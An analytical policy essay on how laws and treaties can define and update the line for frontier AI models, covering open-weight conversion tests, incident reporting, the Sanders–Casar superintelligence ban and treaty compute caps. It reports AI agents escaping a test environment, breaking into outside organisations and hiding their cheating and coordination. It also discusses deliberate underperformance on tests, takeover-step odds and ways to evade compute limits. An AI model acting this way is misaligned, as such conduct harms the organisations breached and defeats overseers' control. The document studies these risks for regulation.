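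This is good evidence that filtering works better than the alternatives, but it doesn't show that a filtered model is safe against a determined group. Training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, or $17 of computing at the same prices. Finding the right text would probably cost an attacker much more than the computing. Moonshot's result suggests that filtering may work better for specialised facts about biology than for hacking.

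The word "restored" would be a poor choice for an AI statute because a model trained on filtered data never had the ability, so teaching it the missing material would not restore anything. "Converted" would cover both these models and those that have been through unlearning.

### Could anyone still publish weights?

Developers who publish weights object that a strict modification clause would make open release impossible. A company that sells access to its model can watch for misuse, withdraw a faulty version and refuse to fine-tune it for a suspicious customer, but a company that has published the weights can do none of this for copies on other people's computers. If the law classifies a model by the worst thing anyone could turn it into, the developer has to answer for what strangers do, even though it cannot identify or stop them. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, made a similar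 argument against SB 1047 in *Fortune* in August 2024, writing that developers cannot predict every use of their models.

Such a clause could block a lot of useful work. Universities, small companies and safety researchers use open weights to study and adapt models that they could not afford to train. *Deep Ignorance* depended on researchers' ability to alter a model's weights and training data freely. A clause that covered every model that could be modified in a harmful way would prohibit nearly all of this work, much as Thomas feared that the reasoning about unfinished guns would extend to every AR-15.

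But a clause need not be that broad, and a developer can test for convertibility before release. OpenAI did so with its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how the company's researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. Even then it performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" capability threshold in both areas, and OpenAI published the weights. A statute with a conversion budget would require much the same test, preferably run by an independent party, and a model that passed could be released.

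A law could also count only the capability a new model adds to what is already available. Prohibiting a model prevents little harm if people can already download an equally capable one. But a regulator who always reasoned this way would have to accept one small increase in capability after another. Comparing new models with what was available in a fixed year, as some companies do in their biology tests, would avoid that.

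These replies do not help a developer whose model fails. If a small team can turn the model into a serious aid to biological weapons for $10,000, the clause will prevent open release, as intended. The developer could still sell supervised access. The objection is stronger where the restricted ability is useful and widespread, as in cybersecurity, because defenders need many of the same skills as attackers.

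The test has to come before publication because an open-weight model can cross the line later without any action by its developer. A cheaper fine-tuning method might let a team do for $10,000 next year what would cost $1 million today. ATF can tell manufacturers to stop selling a kit, and California can stop dealers from ordering more of a pistol. A regulator can likewise order websites to remove a model, but people who have already downloaded it will keep their copies. It would therefore make sense to set the conversion budget for open weights well above what an attacker is likely to spend today, and to use a lower one for models that stay on their developers' computers.

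## Deciding who interprets and updates the line

A conversion budget set in dollars and operations still contains terms that people can dispute, such as "experienced" engineer. If a developer and a regulator disagree over a term's meaning, a court makes the final decision. American federal courts used to accept many of regulators' interpretations, but since 2024 they have had to interpret the law themselves.

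### Who fills the gaps in a definition

Under a doctrine named after *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court case, a judge who found a statute ambiguous had to accept the responsible agency's interpretation if it was reasonable, even if the judge preferred another. The Court abandoned the doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* on 28 June 2024, two weeks after its bump-stock ruling. Herring fishermen had challenged a rule that made them pay for the observers on their boats, and the Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. An agency's view now counts only as far as judges find it persuasive.

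Justice Kagan warned in dissent that courts would "play a commanding role" in deciding which rules constrain AI. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* calls this somewhat exaggerated, because Congress can still explicitly tell an agency to define a term. But it has become much riskier for an agency to rely on implied power, inferring from the job a statute gives it that it may also define the statute's words.

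A dispute about electric motors shows the difference. In 2010 the Department of Energy issued a rule that defined a "small electric motor" as one with 0.25 to 3 horsepower. The Energy Policy and Conservation Act let the department set efficiency standards for small electric motors but did not explicitly let it define them. The Act's definition refers to an industry standard from 1987 and gives no maximum horsepower. The National Electrical Manufacturers Association (NEMA), which had published that standard, sued, arguing that motors of 1 to 3 horsepower were too powerful to be "small".

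The court ruled for the department in 2011 because it found the Act ambiguous about these motors and the department's definition reasonable. Under *Chevron*, it did not have to decide whether NEMA's definition was better.

If the same dispute arose over a new rule today, the department could argue that its power to set standards implies a power to say which motors they cover. NEMA could answer that Congress had already written a definition and left the department nothing to define. If the court agreed with NEMA on that point, it would compare the two definitions and choose the one closer to the Act. The department might still persuade the court, for example by showing that engineers in 1987 called a two-horsepower motor small, but a reasonable definition would no longer be enough to win. The 2011 decision still stands, because *Loper Bright* left earlier rulings in place.

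Suppose Congress enacted the 2024 draft of SB 1047, which covered models expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. An agency that accepted the estimate of sixfold annual algorithmic progress might announce that 2.8 × 10^24 operations were enough to reach that performance by 2026. A developer just above that figure could argue in court that Congress had never authorised the agency to set a numerical threshold. Congress could address that argument by giving the agency this power in the statute.

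Even an explicit power to update the line can be too narrow. An agency with power to update "the quantity of computing" probably could not switch to a capability index. If Congress instead let the agency choose any "technical conditions", its choice could be challenged under the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in 2022, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations* gives the example of an agency that has used compute for ten years and then adds a capability test to cover a new, efficient kind of AI. A sceptical court might find that the general wording did not clearly authorise the new test. Congress could reduce this risk by listing the measures the agency may use, such as compute, pretraining loss and test results.

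*Loper Bright* applies to federal agencies and federal statutes. A dispute about SB 53 would instead depend largely on how much weight California's courts give to state agencies' interpretations.

### Fair notice and doubtful crimes

Under the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, a court can refuse to apply a law so vague that it gives ordinary people no fair notice of what it prohibits, or lets officials enforce it however they like. The judge in *Forbes* refused to apply the Analogue Act to AET on this ground. Courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation with civil penalties, because companies can take legal advice or ask the regulator. A court might therefore uphold a reporting duty for models that "significantly help" novices but reject a prison sentence based on the same phrase.

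Fair notice also limits an agency's power to apply a new policy to past conduct. In 2012 the Supreme Court threw out a penalty of about $1.24 million against ABC television stations for a few seconds of nudity in a 2003 police drama, because the Federal Communications Commission had announced its stricter policy only after the broadcast. An AI regulator that lowered a threshold and then punished a developer for an earlier release would face the same objection.

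The rule of lenity, which favours the accused when a criminal law remains doubtful, can apply outside criminal trials. In 1992 the Supreme Court considered a pistol sold with a kit that let the owner turn it into either a legal long-barrelled rifle or an illegal short-barrelled one. ATF demanded the $200 tax on making a short-barrelled rifle, and the manufacturer sued for a refund. Although this was a civil tax case, the lead opinion applied lenity because the same definition was also used to impose criminal penalties, and the manufacturer won.

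If an AI law used one definition of "frontier model" for both reporting duties and crimes, a court that narrowed the definition to protect a defendant would also narrow what developers had to report. Drafters can avoid this by giving the criminal provisions their own, tighter definition.

### What counts as a serious incident

European courts give more weight to a law's purpose. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes the usual method as looking at the wording, then the surrounding law, then the purpose. In 2026 these supported different answers to a question that determined what the AI Office would learn about.

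Providers of models with systemic risk must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

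Legislators wrote this definition for AI systems with a specific purpose and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported that businesses had criticised the definition's vague terms well before the incidents below. Those incidents all involved OpenAI's agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools.

| Incident | What happened | Formal report to the AI Office |
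|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, May 2026 | Agents flooded a software registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials | No |
| Australian health portal, June 2026 | Agents breached a government website | OpenAI has not said |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Agents escaped a test environment and broke into a company that hosts AI models | Yes |
| German-language website | Agents used it as an improvised discussion forum | No |

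The descriptions of the first three incidents come from the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. Independent security researchers made the fourth, which involved the RubyGems registry, public. Euractiv reported it in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, and the European Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on it. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm claims that they tried to exploit security flaws.

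Even the Hugging Face break-in fits the statutory definition poorly. Nobody died, and the company does not count as critical infrastructure. "Serious harm to property" comes closest, but in the rules for AI systems "property" seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines solve this by treating serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. However, they refer to breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", which might cover only attacks on a model. LawAI argues that the phrase also covers attacks by a model, because one of the Commission's examples is a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment.

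This reading is sensible because the duty exists to tell the regulator about dangers it cannot see for itself. But the guidelines do not bind courts, and a company facing a fine could argue that the Commission had added a fifth item to a list of four.

A second dispute concerns the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market. The Hugging Face break-in was mainly the work of an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released it on 9 July, after the incident had begun but before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brings the incident within the Act and that a useful report must then describe the internal model too. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, goes further, arguing that the Act may cover models that companies never release. Constantin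 (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, mentions lawyers who take the opposite view, that the exemption puts testing out of the regulator's reach.

The AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, one of whose models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the inquiry as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that by late November the Office had asked for more, including how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU. The Office had therefore not learned the number of incidents through the reporting duty.

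California's definition is narrower still. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control or a theft of model weights only if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer only if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The model must also have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its internal model was.

LawAI recommends that California define reportable incidents by observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack by itself, whether or not harm follows. Developers would report such events for any general-purpose model, regardless of compute. This would produce more reports about minor events, but a regulator can discard those quickly. It may never find out about a serious event that nobody reported. The definition would still need some minimum,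 or every failed attempt by an agent to open a blocked web page might count.

### Court cases so far

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the definitions in a frontier AI law. SB 53 took effect only in January, and the AI Office has had enforcement powers only since August. The closest case involves an AI company, but the law at issue is a procurement statute.

In March 2026 the US Defense Department excluded Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused to allow Claude's use for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department relied on two laws with similar definitions of "supply chain risk". The 2011 law refers to the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system or "otherwise subvert" it, while the 2018 law refers to "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it.

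A federal court in California decided that the older definition required a bad motive, which Anthropic did not have. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the newer definition. The majority used a dictionary in which "manipulate" can mean to operate or control something skilfully, so motive did not matter.

LawAI criticises this reading for covering almost any design decision. Under it, a software company that stops updating an old product has also deliberately controlled it in a way that denies agencies its use. The congressional hearings and reports behind the 2018 law discussed spies and hidden sabotage, not a supplier that openly states what its product will not do. But Congress replaced "adversary" with "any person", and a court has reason to give that change some effect. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to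 rehear the case.

The ruling also shows a limit of *Loper Bright*. The judges decided for themselves what "manipulate" meant, but they deferred to the department on whether the risk was significant and whether national security required the exclusion. An AI law that lets an agency act against "significant" risks may similarly leave the agency a good deal of discretion.

### Ways to change the number

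A court can interpret an outdated threshold such as 10^26 but cannot replace it with a better figure. The main ways of changing a law's coverage differ in who decides and how long they take.

| Method | Who decides | Typical time | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amending a statute | Legislature | Under eight months for the 2026 AI Act changes, often years | A vote of elected members |
| US agency rulemaking | Agency | Several months to several years | Public comment, White House review and courts |
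| EU delegated act | European Commission | Drafting, then usually three to six months for objections | Parliament or Council can block it |
| EU designation of one model | European Commission | Depends on the case | The provider can contest it |
| SB 53's annual review | Department of Technology recommends, legislature decides | Up to a year, plus the time to pass a bill | The legislature can ignore it |

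An American agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments, respond to them, and then wait 30 to 60 days before the final rule takes effect. White House review of major rules typically adds several months. If all this takes 18 months and training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that took 10^26 operations to train at the start takes about 6.8 × 10^24 at the end. Agencies can skip steps for "good cause", as the Bureau of Industry and Security did when it waived the waiting period for some of its October 2023 chip controls. Congress can also write a shorter procedure into the statute.

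In the EU, a delegated act lets the Commission change specified details of a law without passing a new one. Under the AI Act, the Commission must use this power when necessary to keep the compute threshold in line with the state of the art. It does not appear to have changed the 10^25 figure yet. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) that the Commission planned to brief governments that September, and that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. In an internal list from February 2026, the Commission made the threshold review a priority for the year but postponed work on the other criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

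The European Commission can correct individual errors without changing the threshold by designating a capable model that falls below it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It considers criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users, and says autonomy and tool use can be decisive for models that power agents. The model's provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

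Maldonado explains in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the provider of a model above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Designation and rebuttal make the European definition more accurate than the threshold alone, but each case takes staff time.

SB 53 gives California's Department of Technology only an advisory role. The department's first recommendations on the law's definitions are due by 1 January 2027, and no official proposal to replace the 10^26 threshold seems to have appeared by early December. Newsom has separately ordered state agencies to recommend a new definition of reportable incidents that covers cases like Hugging Face. Legislatures can sometimes move quickly, as New York did when it amended its RAISE Act in March 2026, three months after the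 governor signed it. But the amendments removed the clause on distilled models, which made the law easier to avoid.

### Speed against control

A seemingly technical update to a threshold can greatly change which models a law covers. Kumar and Manning forecast that raising the European threshold to 10^26 would exclude roughly half or more of the models it would otherwise cover by the end of 2028. Elected legislators have a good claim to make that choice, and developers planning a training run need to know the threshold in advance. But legislators may take years to notice that the threshold no longer works. A regulator that can act quickly may also depend heavily on the industry's advice, as the repeated increases in the computer export limits showed.

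*LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) suggests keeping the regulator's power but narrowing it. The legislature would state the law's purpose and limit updates to, for example, models that are the most advanced in some field or that substantially increase a named risk. Regularly scheduled reviews would make changes easier to predict. Maldonado would have a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, maintain a capability-based definition in consultation with companies. Such a definition would track danger better than compute does, but the regulated companies would help write the test, so the center should publish their submissions and its reasons.

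A statute could combine these ideas by letting the regulator raise or lower the threshold once a year by a factor of no more than ten. That range would accommodate a sixfold gain in efficiency. The new threshold would apply only to training runs that begin at least six months later, and a larger change would need a vote. In an emergency, the regulator could issue a temporary order that lapses unless the legislature confirms it. A developer would know the worst case for its next training run, and the regulator could not extend a law covering a few frontier models to every chatbot.

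### Borrowing from tax law

Even an annual update comes after someone has found a way around the old text. In tax law, courts try to stop schemes that nobody foresaw. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), a woman wanted to take shares that her company owned without paying tax on a dividend. She created a second company, moved the shares into it, and dissolved it within days, which left her with the shares. Each step followed the tax code's wording on corporate reorganisations. The US Supreme Court made her pay anyway, because the second company had no business purpose.

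Congress wrote a version of this principle into the tax code in 2010. Where the rule applies, a transaction must change the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way apart from the tax saved, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose besides saving tax. The United Kingdom's general anti-abuse rule of 2013 targets arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. The tax authority must consult an independent panel before applying it.

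An AI law could similarly require the regulator to disregard arrangements whose main purpose is to avoid a threshold. Suppose a company has one subsidiary train a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and another continue training it with the same amount, so that neither reaches the threshold of 10^26. If the split has no technical or commercial reason, the regulator would add the two together. The rule would not affect a company that uses 5 × 10^25 operations because its methods are efficient.

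A developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^25 is harder to judge, because it did use less compute. If the clause covers that developer, the threshold loses much of its clarity. Chip export limits would have had the same problem if designing a chip to fall just below them had counted as misconduct. The clause should therefore cover artificial steps, such as splitting a training run on paper, and leave real reductions to the next update of the threshold.

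It should also carry civil penalties only, because defendants could challenge a crime defined by the "main purpose" of a training plan under the vagueness doctrine and the rule of lenity. American tax law offers a way to limit the remaining uncertainty. The penalty for a transaction without economic substance is 20 percent of the unpaid tax if the taxpayer disclosed the relevant facts and 40 percent if not. An AI law could likewise let developers describe unusual training arrangements to the regulator beforehand and reserve its heaviest fines for those that hid them.

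## Drafting an outright ban: superintelligence bills and treaty limits

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, would permanently ban AI that outperforms humans at most intellectual work. A developer that misjudges whether its model crosses that line could be shut down and people could go to prison, whereas a developer that misjudges a reporting threshold can usually fix the mistake by filing a late form. Several treaty drafts with the same aim ban large training runs instead, so nobody has to compare a model with a person.

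### What the bill would ban

The sponsors published a short summary when they announced the bill on 3 September. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, define artificial superintelligence in two ways, and a system that meets either definition is banned:

- It "exhibits" abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or it "can easily be modified" to do so.
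- It has "sufficient capabilities" to plan a takeover that strips humanity of its power and to carry it out, for example by overthrowing or "undermining" the US government.

The introduced text seems to be narrower. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes it as covering a system that beats human performance in "most" domains or tasks, so a system that only matches people would not be covered.

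The bill would also immediately pause work on advanced AI, which, according to Stan, means systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would monitor frontier systems and oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

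People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face forced dissolution, or the "corporate death penalty".

*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, explains that the bill also bans any system with even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company. This may be the bill's broadest provision, but the sponsors' short summary leaves it out.

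### Support, opposition and prospects

Sanders argues that it is irresponsible to let the industry's leaders build more advanced products if they admit they are losing control. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that his announcement also mentioned the Hugging Face break-in. Some people inside the industry agree. In ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), an OpenAI safety researcher says that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Casar says no other industry sets its own limits according to how much risk it is willing to take.

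Opponents argue that a ban would give up the benefits of more capable AI. Daniel Castro (2026) of ITIF, a technology policy think tank, argues that such AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and lower costs for families. This is a serious objection to the pause and the ban on precursors, which would affect systems that companies are building now. It is a weaker objection to a ban on superintelligence alone, because today's models would stay available and could still help medical researchers.

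Reason's stronger objection to the bill is that the sponsors described current models as having two of the banned traits. Reason also objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done, but every capability line does this, including the one around machine guns. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

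ABC News gave the bill "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won both houses in November, but unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. President Trump, who told the UN in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", could veto it. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and thinks some Republicans might support it. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that Britain also has a bill to ban superintelligence.

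### Which human?

The summary does not specify whether "human" performance means that of an average adult, a typical professional or the best specialist in each field. The best models of late 2026 already outperform the average adult at programming, advanced mathematics, translation and recall of medical facts. If the average adult is the standard, the September wording would ban products that people use every day.

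Suppose a regulator tests a model on 100 intellectual tasks. The table uses invented results to show how much a ban's coverage of the model depends on which human it is compared with and on a few words in the legal definition.

| Comparison | Model at least equals the human | Model beats the human | "Match or exceed" across "a broad range" | "Exceed" in "most" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average adult | 92 tasks | 88 tasks | Banned | Banned |
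| Typical professional in the field | 63 tasks | 48 tasks | Probably banned | Allowed |
| Best specialist in the field | 24 tasks | 15 tasks | Unclear | Allowed |

"Most" at least implies more than half. "A broad range" has no minimum, and 24 tasks spread over a dozen fields might well qualify.

The word "match" would also extend the bill's ban to human-level AI, under the name of superintelligence. In a Google DeepMind report, Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues (2026) distinguish human-level artificial general intelligence from superintelligence, and Roll Call notes that superintelligence generally means AI beyond the human level. Some supporters may want to ban human-level AI too, but Congress should decide that openly.

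Then someone has to choose the tasks. A list with 40 programming problems and two about running a business would make current models look more superhuman than a list with the numbers reversed. The phrase "domains or tasks" lets a prosecutor count either, and the results could differ, since a model could lead in seven domains out of ten but on fewer than half of the individual tasks.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, defines superintelligence more narrowly. According to Congress Docket, a site that summarises bills, the definition includes long-term autonomous operation as well as superhuman cognitive performance. Under such a definition, a model that answers hard questions very well but cannot stay on task after a day of independent work would not be superintelligent.

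The word "exhibits" causes a separate problem, because a model that deliberately underperforms, or that nobody has tested properly, may have an ability without exhibiting it. A developer worried about the ban would then have a reason to avoid rigorous tests.

### One trait is enough

Five of the six precursor traits appear in Reason's and Roll Call's accounts:

- automating or greatly accelerating AI research
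- getting around restrictions to hack into computers
- helping people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

Read literally, "deceiving humans" covers almost every language model, because even a weak one can write a convincing lie. A student with a small open-weight model on a laptop would possess a banned system. An agent that rewrites its own instructions between tasks arguably modifies its own functions. If prosecutors enforced these words as written, the definition of superintelligence would hardly matter, because the ban on precursors would already cover most AI on the market.

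The research trait, "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, has the wording closest to Casar's skinny bill. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and people could dispute whether that counts as "greatly". But as Reason points out, "automate" has no such qualifier. Software that tries out training settings has automated part of AI research for years. The bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it, so a skinny bill would need a new definition. It could use a measured speedup, as Anthropic's threshold does, and place the duty on the company, since the pace of research is not a property of any one model.

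Reason also reports that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations, so someone can be guilty without intending to break the law. A defendant would have a strong argument that terms this broad make the law unconstitutionally vague.

### Modification becomes easier

The phrase "can easily be modified" serves the same purpose as "readily converted" in gun law. Without it, a company could sell a system one short training run away from superintelligence and let customers do the training. But the summary does not specify who must be able to make the modification easily, or limit what kind of modification counts. It might involve fine-tuning, better software tools, more computing power for each answer or a thousand copies working together.

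The word "easily" will also cover more models over time, even if no one amends the law. Completing an unfinished pistol frame takes about as much work this year as it did last year, but a change to an AI model that once took a research team months may take a group of AI agents a few days. If the agents count as the modifier's tools, each advance in AI research makes older models easier to modify and could bring them under the ban. A system that can do AI research well might even make the modification itself.

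### Proving an ability to disempower humanity

To judge whether a system could overthrow a government, a regulator would have to test parts of such a plan, such as whether the system can break into computers, copy itself, obtain money and hide from the people monitoring it. The regulator would then have to estimate whether the system could carry out the whole plan, because it cannot let the system try.

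The parts don't add up in any simple way. Suppose a takeover needs six steps, and tests show that a system succeeds at each 80 percent of the time. If one failure ends the attempt and the steps are independent, the chance of success is:

0.8^6 ≈ 26%

If the system can try each step up to three times, its chance of succeeding at each one rises to 1 − 0.2^3, or 99.2 percent, and its overall chance rises to about 95 percent. The test results are identical in both cases. The difference is whether people notice the first failure and respond in time, which depends mainly on the defences around the system rather than on the system itself. The bill does not specify how high the chance must be for capabilities to be "sufficient".

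Testing one copy of an AI system can also mislead. More than a thousand agents were involved in the Hugging Face break-in, and Axios reports that they tried to hide their cheating and coordination. A test of one agent alone would not have shown what they could do together.

The reference to "undermining" the US government makes the problem worse, because people undermine governments with leaflets, leaks and jokes, all of which a language model can write. A drafter could address the same concern by replacing the word with specific acts that only a very dangerous system could perform, such as taking control of a power grid and locking out its operators.

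### Leaving the tests to an expert agency

The sponsors could reply that statutes often state a goal and leave experts to work out the tests. Congress requires new medicines to be "safe and effective", and the Food and Drug Administration decides what trials are needed to show it. The bill would create a department and an expert advisory board to do similar work. Members of Congress are not going to write a good benchmark, and any they did write would soon be out of date.

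This is a good reply, but it works only if the statute explicitly gives the department the power to define superintelligence. Otherwise, since *Loper Bright*, a court would decide for itself what "human cognitive performance" means. The statute should also delay criminal penalties until the tests exist. If the ban took effect immediately, an AI developer could break it before the department had hired anyone, whereas a drug company can read the rules before its trials begin.

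Elected legislators should decide which humans a ban compares AI against, though experts can predict the effects of each choice. Banning AI that beats the average adult would stop much of today's industry, while banning AI that beats the best specialists would let companies develop considerably more capable systems.

The temporary pause is easier to apply than the permanent ban because it uses a numerical threshold, the clearest definition in the bill, while the ban has the vaguest. The pause has no end date, so a president who disliked AI could prolong it by leaving posts empty, and one who liked AI could fill them quickly and approve weak rules. The threshold would also have to fall during a long pause, because training keeps getting more efficient.

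### Treaty limits on compute

Treaties have to work between governments that do not trust each other, so most drafts ban training above a set amount of compute. *How to Catch a GPU*, a comparison published in July 2026, lists strict limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Some drafts also cap post-training and add lower tiers in which training is legal but monitored.

The table compares two treaty proposals with the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill. Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues wrote the first in 2025 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that opposes building superintelligence. The second comes from *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute.

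| Proposal | Strict limit on training | Below the limit | Other caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^24 | Monitoring from 10^22 | 10^23 for post-training |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | Safety requirements that rise with the system's abilities | 10^20 operations per second for running a system |
| Sanders–Casar pause | 10^25 | No pause | None reported |

A limit of 10^24 operations is very strict. DeepSeek's V3, released in 2024, took about 3.3 × 10^24 to train, so nobody could legally train a model like it again. People could keep using existing models, including much stronger ones, which is why MIRI's draft caps post-training separately. Without that cap, a company could take a 2026 frontier model and use almost 10^24 operations on reinforcement learning.

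The level of the limit also determines how easy it is to catch someone breaking it. At 40 percent of their rated speed, about 1,000 H100 chips can perform 10^24 operations in a month. With servers and cooling, they would draw roughly 1.4 megawatts, less than many factories use. Reaching 10^27 in a month would take nearly a million chips and 1.4 gigawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Satellite images would almost certainly reveal the larger site but probably not the smaller one. Inspectors enforcing a low limit therefore have to track the chips.

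### From detection to enforcement

MIRI's draft would create a coalition led by the United States and China, with a technical body to carry out inspections. Each country would first declare its AI chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a registered facility, and inspectors would also monitor chip factories so that no new chips go untracked.

Inspectors would then check what the registered chips were doing. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would declare it beforehand and accept monitoring. If purchase records, intelligence or a whistleblower suggested an undeclared site, the technical body could demand an inspection. Member countries could respond to a serious violation with sanctions and, as a last resort, with force against the facility.

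The 16-chip limit is low enough to make a secret run slow. Sixteen H100s at 40 percent of their rated speed perform about 6.3 × 10^15 operations per second, so reaching the strict limit takes:

10^24 ÷ (6.3 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or five years

The same chips pass the lower limit of 10^22 in 18 days. A small unregistered cluster could therefore do work meant to be monitored under the draft, and inspectors would be unlikely to notice.

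Better algorithms shorten the five years. In one year, 16 chips perform about 2 × 10^23 operations, a fifth of the strict limit. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, after eleven months of progress the same chips could reach in one year an ability that now takes 10^24 operations. The draft tries to prevent this by also restricting research that makes AI more capable or harder to monitor. Restricting research is much more intrusive than counting chips, because researchers can think of better algorithms without owning chips.

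Distributed training offers another way around the limit. In ordinary training, all the chips communicate constantly, so they are usually kept in one place. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind described DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. With eight groups of chips, it worked as well as ordinary training with 500 times less communication. The next year, Prime Intellect used a version of it to train a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with chips on three continents. That took about 6 × 10^22 operations, six times the level at which MIRI's monitoring would begin.

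Under such a treaty, five sites with 16 H100s each could together perform 10^24 operations in a year. Each site could train a model of roughly 70 billion parameters in memory. Sending a full set of changes to the model, at two bytes per parameter, would take about 20 minutes on a fast office connection. A treaty can easily count linked sites as one cluster, as the American rule on remote access to chips already does. But inspectors could miss the link, because each site would look much like a small company.

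A higher limit is harder to evade this way. A secret run of 10^27 operations would need about 5,000 such sites for a year, and someone would probably notice the purchases or reveal the project. But a treaty with that limit would permit far more powerful AI. With either limit, most countries with large chip stocks would have to join. Casar said that some people in the tech industry oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would make such an agreement official US policy, but Trump has rejected what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

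### A redraft of the comparison with humans

A drafter could keep the aim of the bill's first definition and replace "match or exceed human cognitive performance" with four provisions:

- Compute trigger: Anyone planning to train a general-purpose AI system with more than 10^25 operations must notify the department before starting. The total covers every stage of training, any earlier model that the developer builds on or distils, and the making of synthetic data. The department may also order a test of a smaller system if it has evidence of similar ability.
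- Capability test: The department tests the system at set points during training and before anyone uses it, even inside the company. The test has ten tasks in each of ten fields, and each task takes a specialist at least a week. The system is superintelligent if it beats the best of five specialists, who work without AI, on at least six tasks in at least eight fields.
- Modification clause: The system also counts as superintelligent if five experienced engineers can bring it up to that level in 30 days with 10^23 operations, including those that AI assistants use. After a system passes this check, anyone may modify it within that budget without giving notice.
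- Named updater: Once a year, the Secretary of Artificial Intelligence may replace tasks and move the compute figure up or down by no more than a factor of ten, with six months' notice. Congress must approve any change to the fields, the specialists or the pass marks.

A closing sentence would limit the crime to people who knowingly continue to train, copy or run a system after the department has told them in writing that it is superintelligent.

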